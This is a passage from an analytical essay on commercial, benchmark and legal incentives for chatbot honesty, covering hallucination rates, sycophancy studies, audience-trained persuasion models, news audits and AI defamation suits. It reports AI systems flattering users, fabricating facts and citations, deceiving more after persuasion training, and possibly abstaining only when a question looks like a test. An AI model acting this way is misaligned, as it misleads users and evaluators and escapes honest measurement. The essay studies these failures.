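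The rate can mislead in other ways too. A model can get a low rate by refusing to answer almost every question. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 40 of the questions it abstains on, it would have 85 right, 5 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 9% to 33%, even though it made no more errors than before.

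Buyers mostly see the overall ranking, so it matters how much the Intelligence Index rewards abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the current index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Even with accuracy weighted more heavily, system B would contribute 9.0 points to the index and system A 6.4. Starting from B's results, one more guess raises the index only if the system is more than about 50% sure, almost the same threshold as under a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

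The other 85% of the index does much less to encourage models to admit doubt. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, models state their confidence in each answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

### Whether publishing the rate changed behaviour

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported results very like system A's. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It came only third on the Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* net score, with 20, yet it led the overall index by three points. Later models from the three largest American developers went in different directions:

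| Developer | Model in April 2026 | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra (September): 51% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon (October, revised test): 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Fable 5.1 (September): about 70% |

OpenAI's rate rose before it fell. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model between the two in the table. Astra then lowered the rate to 51% while answering 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly, so the improvement didn't come at the expense of correct answers.

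Google's fall, from 50% to 11%, is the largest, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. In October, between the two, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and added new ones. Those changes seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% on the revised test.

Anthropic's rise reflects a milder decline in honesty than it first suggests. The figure for Fable 5.1 is derived from its accuracy and net score, and the same arithmetic shows that it answered 67% of the questions correctly and 24% wrongly, compared with about 46% and 20% for Opus 4.7. The newer model answered far more questions correctly with only slightly more errors, but it abstained much less often when it lacked the answer.

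Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are now close to real examples of systems A and B. On the revised test, Fable answers 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, while Carbon answers about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Carbon leads on the net score, 54 to 46, despite its lower accuracy.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to publication. At least one developer now advertises a hallucination rate. OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, on a measure that produces much lower numbers. Within hours OpenAI had changed the figure to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said that such fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the model's performance and allow meaningful comparisons. But GPT-5.6 Sol guessed more than its predecessor, even though Artificial Analysis had been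 publishing rates for months before its release. OpenAI's researchers had also diagnosed the problem before the benchmark existed, so Astra might have improved anyway. The record shows at most that publication gave developers a reason to build models that abstain, and that some have since done so.

Models don't seem to be gaming the revised test by memorising its published questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published and unpublished questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. But the unpublished questions have the same form, so this comparison wouldn't detect a model that has learned to abstain on short factual questions but still bluffs when writing a business plan.

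### Longer answers and repeated questions

Most requests people make of chatbots don't have one-line answers. A report on a bicycle shop might contain fifty claims, and the chatbot might have good grounds for only forty. Declining to write the report wouldn't be useful, so the chatbot has to drop or qualify the other ten claims, and a grader has to find them.

*HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of several turns about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims. An AI judge retrieves the sources and checks whether they support what the model wrote. Even with web search, the best system tested, a model from late 2025, hallucinated about 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that access to sources doesn't by itself stop a model from misreporting them.

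*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, takes the opposite approach and uses 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. This scoring comes closer to detecting lucky guesses, because a model that guessed forty-one repairs a week would probably give a different number next time. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time. HalluHard can, because it checks claims against sources, but it can't detect when a supported claim was a lucky guess.

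Many benchmarks for long tasks check less than HalluHard does. AA-Briefcase, in which models complete multi-week business projects, is one of the heaviest components of the Intelligence Index, at 15%. AI judges grade some of the finished work against pass-or-fail criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, these judges don't see the source files that the work cites, and they are told to check that citations are present, specific and well-formed, not whether the sources support the claims. A citation to a real source that doesn't say what the writer claims can therefore pass unless another criterion catches it. The company also runs a stricter test of legal work, which isn't part of the index. Judges in that test compare each document with the source files and give no credit for a task if they find a material hallucination.

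None of these tests detects slanted answers. The reply that praised the town's cycling and left out the seventh month contained no false statement or citation. The tests also miss flattery, because the examiner asking the questions has no plan to defend. BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev created to see whether models go along with nonsensical questions, comes somewhat closer to measuring it. GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computation before answering, accepted more nonsense there than the standard GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Gostev attributes this to models often using the extra reasoning to justify the nonsense. In terms of the multitask model, the work that raises scores on other tests makes a kind of honesty worse here.

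A test also can't show directly what a model does when nobody is testing it. Open rubrics make this problem worse, because a stated penalty is a sign that the question is part of a test. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be, and the shop owner didn't. A model could abstain perfectly whenever a question mentions a penalty and guess at everything else. Public trackers of how often AI agents cheat on tasks cover some conduct of this kind, but they are also tests.

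### Whether calibration carries over

One reply is that calibration is a general skill. If training rewards a model for accurately estimating how likely its answers are to be correct, the model may use those estimates everywhere, including in long answers and in conversations with people who want to hear good news. Then developers wouldn't need a separate test for every kind of dishonesty.

Some evidence supports a modest version of this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence with each answer. Each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score. The average penalty is always lowest when the model states its actual confidence. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.24 on average by saying 60%, since 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, but loses 0.33 by saying 90%. Calibration improved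 without any loss of accuracy, and it also improved on kinds of question that weren't in the training. Training for right answers alone made calibration worse.

This scoring rule also fixes a weakness of abstention. Under a threshold of 75%, a model that is 70% sure and one that is 5% sure both score highest by answering "I don't know", even though the first model's guess would be useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of answers into right, wrong and abstained is deliberately simple, and suggest extending it to phrases such as "I would guess".

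Astra's results are weaker evidence of the same sort. Its hallucination rate was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on both AA-Omniscience and OpenAI's own measure. For OpenAI's measure, Fortune reports corrected figures of 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. An improvement on two different measures is less likely to be the result of gaming one of them.

All of this concerns questions with checkable answers. Longer factual answers would probably benefit somewhat too, because a calibrated model has the information it needs to qualify its doubtful claims. Even that isn't guaranteed, given Miao and Ungar's evidence that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its internal signal of accuracy. There is much less reason to expect an improvement in slant and flattery. A chatbot could correctly put the shop's chance of surviving its first year at 40% when anyone asks for the figure, and still answer the owner's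 vaguer question with three encouraging facts.

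## Competition and reputation: what users, buyers and the press reward

A developer whose chatbot gives flattering or slanted advice would still lose money if users left for a more honest one. Kazeev and Phan write that people name honesty among the qualities they value most in AI, but that the feedback they give during a conversation rewards the opposite. This can happen even when people sincerely want honesty. The bicycle shop owner may want a candid adviser, but she rates the answer on the day she reads it, months before the money runs out.

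Most users also do little checking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers. Settling for "good enough" is sensible for a recipe or a film recommendation, but it means that a developer will rarely lose a customer over a link to a source that doesn't support the answer.

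### What people rate highly in the moment

The best evidence on flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, took the user's side. Some of the prompts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed plainly harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position.

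These figures don't prove flattery by themselves, because a model might be more lenient than Reddit towards everyone, not just the user. The experiments that followed, with 2,405 people in the United States, avoid this problem by controlling what the chatbot said. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to side with them or not to. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

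After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% higher than the others on being in the right, and 10% lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

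Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective, fair or honest. So some users who return to a flatterer think they are getting candour rather than comfort, as one would expect of a credence good. Telling people that they were dealing with a machine didn't help much. Participants rated the source lower when told it was an AI system rather than a person, but the same flattering replies shifted their view of the quarrel just as much.

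It is less certain how far this carries over to the market. Participants said they would return, but nobody tracked whether they did, and nobody had to choose between two chatbots. The study also compared approving replies with disapproving ones. It had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the effect may be a dislike of criticism. A developer deciding how candid to be faces much the same problem either way. Someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice might later abandon the chatbot, but only if they traced the loss to the advice.

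### From a thumbs-up to a flattering model

Training can amplify even a preference of 9% or 13%. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

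According to the company's account, fine-tuning uses a set of reward signals that score the model's responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users never see most of the responses a model writes in training, so a developer who wants to use such clicks typically trains a second model to predict them.

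Suppose a developer combines two signals for the bicycle shop question. The main one, which rewards accuracy and usefulness, gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The predicted thumbs-up gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has weight w and the main one has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering reply: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

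The flattering reply wins once w exceeds 0.375. With a weight of 0.35, training pushes the model towards candour, and with 0.4 it pushes the model towards flattery. A small change in the mix can therefore reverse the direction of training, although each part looks harmless. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that its changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not be the only cause.

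OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Users liked the new model, but the test measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could support their concern, and it released the update because users had reacted well. Its first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

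The public noticed within days, partly because the flattery was so crude. In one widely shared exchange, a user presented a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, and the model called it genius. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch, and to give testers' judgement more weight even when user data looked good. Reputation clearly had an effect here, but it is harder to see how it would have corrected a model that was only a little too kind about real business plans. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested caused no comparable outcry.

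### Models trained to win customers

OpenAI wasn't trying to build a flatterer, but a company that uses a model to sell headphones has a more direct interest in what its customers believe. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models only to win over an audience. It used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

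OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a different biography. Each person read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, so it can learn which parts of a message worked.

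Finally, GPT-4o compared 1,024 new messages per task with the original description, biography or article, and flagged those that misrepresented it. These are the results for text feedback, with each trained model competing against its untrained version:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
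| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The changes were often small enough for a reader to miss. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The silicone claim may even be true, which makes it similar to the forty-one repairs a week.

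El and Zou's headline result for the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two training runs. The 6.3% means that Llama won 56.3% of its contests after rejection fine-tuning, and in that run deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the text feedback run and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training, so I would not rely much on the 14.0% figure.

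The social media result is much stronger. In one Qwen run, engagement rose 7.5% while disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 to 49 false posts in 1,024. All three checks agreed closely. But on the same task, Llama produced fewer false posts after training. In the election task, training also made campaign statements more populist and added attacks on a "radical progressive left".

Llama won about 56 percent of its sales contests, while the share of deceptive pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all of its advantage must have come from something other than lying, probably better writing. A company tempted by this kind of training could therefore filter out the deceptive pitches and keep most of the sales. El and Zou suggest running checks of this kind during training. Whether companies would pay for the filter depends on whether anyone would penalise them for leaving it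 out.

### What simulated audiences can show

El and Zou tested one result on people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from trained Llama and one from the untrained version, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share it had won with the simulated audience. So GPT-4o-mini was a good stand-in for human readers, at least in this task.

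But neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product. Real shoppers return a watch case that turns out to be hard plastic, and they leave bad reviews. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. The experiment isolates the pressure from an audience that can't check the claims, so it is a better guide to advice about cash flow than to sales of watch cases.

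The results also depend on how the researchers simulate the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, such as age, sex, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average across models and training methods. Disinformation in elections didn't rise on average, and in social media it rose by an average of 9%, compared with 71% when they used the biographies.

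Simulated audiences may become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them, because the real customer reading a sales pitch will then be a language model. Sellers can train against a close copy of that customer as often as they like.

### Whether business buyers pay for reliability

The usual reply is that individuals chatting about their quarrels are the wrong customers to look at. A company that uses a model in its claims department bears the cost of errors, has staff to test the model, and signs contracts large enough to get a developer's attention. Before buying, it can test competing models on a thousand old cases with known answers.

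If an insurer's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 2% wrong, and each error costs €50 in refunds and staff time, the insurer loses €10,000 a month. It would pay up to €5,000 a month more for a model that made half as many errors. Few individual subscribers have a reason to pay that much for reliability.

In 2026 OpenAI advertised Astra's hallucination rate, which is some evidence that sellers think buyers care about it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by the consultancy Bain and by IBM, which found that companies investing in responsible AI and its governance can adopt AI faster. If a cautious legal department approves a reliable system sooner, reliability has commercial value even when customers never hear about it.

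The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this has much effect. Most evaluations test the model alone, but a buyer needs to know how the model will perform with the buyer's own documents, staff and customers. A large buyer can find that out for itself, but it usually keeps the results internal, so they don't help the next buyer.

A deeper problem is that the insurer loses money only on errors that customers notice. If one customer in ten notices a wrong answer, the monthly loss falls from €10,000 to €1,000, and halving the errors saves only €500. If the chatbot wrongly tells customers that their policies don't cover water damage, the insurer saves money on every customer who believes it. Business buyers have much less reason to pay for a model that is honest with their customers than for one that is honest with them, and a marketing department may want the sort of model that El and Zou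 trained.

### Advertising inside assistants

Advertising gives developers a similar reason to tolerate slant in their own products. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest subscription. It said it would label the advertisements and keep them separate from the answers, and that advertisers would not influence what ChatGPT wrote.

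The promise covers the most obvious abuse, a paid recommendation disguised as advice. It does less about the weaker incentive to keep people talking because longer conversations earn more money. Papakonstantinou and colleagues fear that AI will repeat the history of social media, where revenue depended on attention and companies designed for attention rather than for the user's benefit. An assistant that told the shop owner to drop her plan would end a conversation that might have gone on to accounting software, card readers and shop insurance, each with its own advertisers. The company could make such advice less likely without anyone ordering it, just by choosing the candidate model whose users stayed longest.

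None of this shows that advertising has slanted ChatGPT's answers. A user cannot tell, because a slanted answer could contain only true statements. Researchers could find out more by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, and before and after an advertiser starts paying. If OpenAI keeps its promise, such tests would be the best way to prove it.

### What becomes a scandal

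Bad publicity can hurt a company even when its customers are happy. In February 2023 Google published a demonstration of Bard, its first public answer to ChatGPT. In it, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had done so in 2004, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and announced a programme for outside testers to try Bard before its release.

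Microsoft had demonstrated its own chatbot the day before Google's share price fell. The chatbot's summary of a financial report from the clothing company Gap contained several wrong figures, including the operating margin. Somebody compared the summary with the report about a week later, and the discovery drew far less attention than Google's error, although investors would normally care more about operating margins than about the history of astronomy. Checking the margin meant opening a long document, whereas an astronomer could reject the one-sentence telescope claim from memory.

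In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software, which condensed several notifications into one line, displayed a summary under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, was alive and in custody. The BBC complained. More false summaries followed, including one that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized the rest so that users could tell them from the original text.

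In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that don't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. As with the invented cases that law firms have cited, anyone could have discovered the false references by looking them up. Deloitte's corrected version removed them and disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, but kept the recommendations.

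The Deloitte case also fits poorly with the argument about business buyers. The customer was a government department that had paid a lot and had good reason to want sound research, yet it accepted and published the report. An outsider who happened to know the field caught the errors.

All of these errors were short, and someone could refute each of them with one fact. Most were also embarrassing enough for people to retell. The BBC had a further reason to complain, because Apple had put the false headline under its name. In the four-factor comparison, such errors are likely to be detected, easy to attribute and followed by a large loss, so companies have good reason to prevent them. The repairs were just as specific. Apple removed one kind of summary, and Deloitte replaced its footnotes, but replacing footnotes doesn't show whether the rest of the report followed from the evidence.

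### What audits of news answers find

An audit checks the answers to a fixed set of questions for every fault, including the dull ones. One of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use their broadcaster's reporting where possible. They graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context.

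The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as claims that the cited source doesn't support, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% of answers lacked the context a reader would need to avoid being misled. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

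Some of these errors were as absurd as those in the scandals. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Most were less obvious. Perplexity quoted a trade union leader as saying that her members could not "withstand drastic pay reductions", but the BBC had quoted her as saying that they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". ChatGPT told the BBC's testers that police had reopened a murder case after a court cleared the man convicted of it. Police had actually reopened it earlier, while his appeal was under way, and the journalist who graded the answer called it unfair to them. To find either error, a reader would have to compare the answer carefully with the original article.

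The graders were not neutral, because they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. Asking the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material may also have produced sourcing faults that an ordinary question wouldn't. Still, even the 20% figure for accuracy faults is far higher than one would expect from the number of chatbot answers about news that became scandals.

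The BBC could compare its results with those of a smaller audit it had run six months earlier. Answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, problems with context from 22% to 13%, and problems with accuracy from 31% to 25%. This doesn't establish that the first audit's publicity led to the improvement, because the models had changed in the meantime and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

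Over the same period, the share of questions the assistants declined to answer fell from 3% to 0.5%, or 17 questions in 3,113. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. The drop in non-answers was much larger in these tests, from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU. Correct responses therefore rose from about 51% to 65%.

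Whether this was progress depends on how heavily errors count against correct answers. The chatbots gave more correct answers than before and nearly twice as many false ones. If each false answer cancels a correct one, the score falls from 33 to 30. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that AI makers had given their chatbots web access and changed them to decline fewer prompts, which made them more useful for some questions. Accuracy-only benchmarks encourage the same trade. Here users are a plausible source of the pressure, because they notice when a chatbot refuses to answer but mostly don't notice when it repeats a rumour.

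NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. An earlier round found 35%, but NewsGuard had since added a chatbot and used new claims, so the lower figure may not mean that chatbots improved.

It is also hard to turn audit findings into a reputation that buyers can use. In the EBU's study, Gemini was the worst of the four assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the others. A few weeks later, in NewsGuard's test of August 2025, Gemini was the second best of ten, with an error rate of about 17%, according to The Decoder. Both results can be right, because Gemini's weakness in the first audit was sourcing, while the second measured resistance to false claims. But a reader who saw both headlines would have learned little about which chatbot to trust,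 and Google could have quoted only the better result.

The findings did not put people off either. According to the EBU's report, around 7% of people got news from AI assistants in 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the share had reached 10% by the following summer and was still growing, and that the EBU was by then asking for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The publicity does these companies little harm partly because people also blame the news outlets for the errors. In a BBC survey of British adults, 42% said they would trust the original news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

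## Defamation: false statements about identifiable people and companies

The broadcasters who audit chatbots can only embarrass an AI company, but a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue it. Suppose the chatbot had told the bicycle shop owner that her new competitor, whom it named, had been convicted of selling stolen bicycles. He could sue the developer for defamation if this was a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation, reached someone other than him, and caused harm, and if the developer was at fault. Countries and American states define these elements differently, but most of the arguments about AI concern one of them.

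If the competitor really has such a conviction, the statement is true and he has no defamation claim, even if the chatbot made it up.

Few people have sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), from a blog by law professors, counts the two suits it describes as only the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. One likely reason is that a newspaper prints an accusation where its subject can read it, while a chatbot may generate it once, for one user. The subject finds out only if that user mentions it or if he asks the chatbot about himself. The main cases so far are these:

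| Case | Claim in the AI output | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | An activist took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Women had accused the same activist of sexual assault, among much else | Google's motion to dismiss failed in July 2026 |
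| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | An author is serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case survived in September 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state attorney general is suing a solar company | Apparently still undecided |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers lure customers into subscription traps | Interim injunction in May 2026 |

### Warnings and the reasonable reader

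In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the full complaint. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT said it couldn't open documents online, but after two more attempts produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real complaint contained no such accusation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within 90 minutes that the summary was false.

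Judge Tracie Cason ruled against Walters on several independent grounds. The first was that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that the output could be wrong, and he had seen ChatGPT produce made-up information before. Its replies had also included warnings that it couldn't open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit was filed.

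The message about the link was useful to Riehl because it concerned that particular summary. OpenAI's standing warning applies to every answer, so it can't help a reader tell which ones are invented. The warning also costs almost nothing, whereas training a model to recognise when it is inventing something is expensive. If the warning is enough to avoid liability, a developer has little legal reason to pay for the training. The law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers defeat liability, there is no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit.

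AEI, a think tank, views the ruling more favorably, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check a chatbot's output before printing it. That seems fair in Riehl's case, since he was a professional who knew both the product and the subject. But someone who reads a summary at the top of the search results before hiring a builder is in a much weaker position.

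According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested more broadly that ChatGPT's output can never count as fact because it is "probabilistic". Cason's ruling rests on what Riehl knew, so it doesn't adopt this broader argument. The argument would be awkward today for a company that also advertises a hallucination rate of 2%.

Google has tried the disclaimer defence in two other American cases, so far without success. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that in Keene's case, Google argued that ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, as conveying facts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge found that he could not dismiss the claim on that basis because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*,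 likewise refused to assume which warnings Google had shown to which users. Adams added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that any reader believed the accusation. Neither judge decided that disclaimers don't work, and their rulings give Google a reason to make its warnings prominent and record who saw them.

The defence that a reasonable user would not believe a chatbot may weaken as chatbots improve. Inforrm, a media law blog, points out that this defence becomes harder to maintain as people trust AI more. A developer whose chatbot is wrong once in a thousand answers can hardly argue in court that nobody should have relied on it. But that developer will also have far fewer errors to defend, so it still benefits from making the chatbot accurate.

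### When the answer is the company's own statement

A German court has gone further than any American one. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the AI Overview began by confirming that the publisher was known for disreputable practices. It then described the scheme, which supposedly included invoices for services agreed in phone calls that never took place. Some of the claims, such as links between the publisher and other companies, did not appear in any of the web pages the overview cited.

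Google argued that it had only gathered other people's information. It wanted the court to treat it either as a host of other people's content or as an ordinary search engine, which must act only when somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) rejects both comparisons. The judges reasoned that an overview is a new text with its own structure, and that Google alone controls the system that writes it. They were also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a subtle falsehood, because the publisher couldn't sue the cited websites over a claim they had never made.

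The AI label and links to sources didn't protect Google either. German media law takes account of people who read only the front page, so a newspaper can't excuse a false headline by correcting it later in the article. The court applied the same reasoning to Google's overview, which reads as a complete answer and contains no sign that it might be unreliable. A standing warning like the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia therefore gave Google little protection in Munich. A developer there is better protected by checking that each accusation appears in the cited pages, though this isn't a full defence because those pages can also be wrong.

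The injunction bars Google from repeating the specific claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force. No appeal decision appears to have come out by early December 2026.

German law isn't settled. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court dismissed a claim by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about a medical procedure because the overview was not false when read in full. But the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the Munich ruling and one from Berlin a few days later as two sides of a developing debate.

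Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them, doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains why in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). In Starbuck's case, Google didn't contest at this stage that AI output can be defamatory.

### Readers and harm

Robby Starbuck can show what Google's chatbots wrote when he asked about himself, but he also has to show that other people received the statements, because a statement that only its subject has read isn't defamation. His complaint describes, without naming them, a woman who asked him whether reports of assault allegations were true and someone else who believed that he had joined the Capitol riot. The best evidence is in whatever records Google keeps of its users' conversations, and Starbuck can demand those only if the case reaches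 discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

An AI Overview is easier to sue over than a private chat, because many people who type the same search may see much the same text. An accusation is much harder to trace when a chatbot makes it in private chats and words it differently for each user. English law also requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation. Inforrm doubts that someone in Walters's position could do so when the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

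Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss. ABA Journal reports that he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Starbuck, however, alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, and Adams accepted that as enough for now.

Companies may find it easier than individuals to show harm, because they can point to lost customers. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a 2025 lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees. Google's AI had reported that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. A jury can use the value of a lost contract to estimate damages. A company that loses a contract is also more likely to discover the false statement, because the customer may explain why he cancelled.

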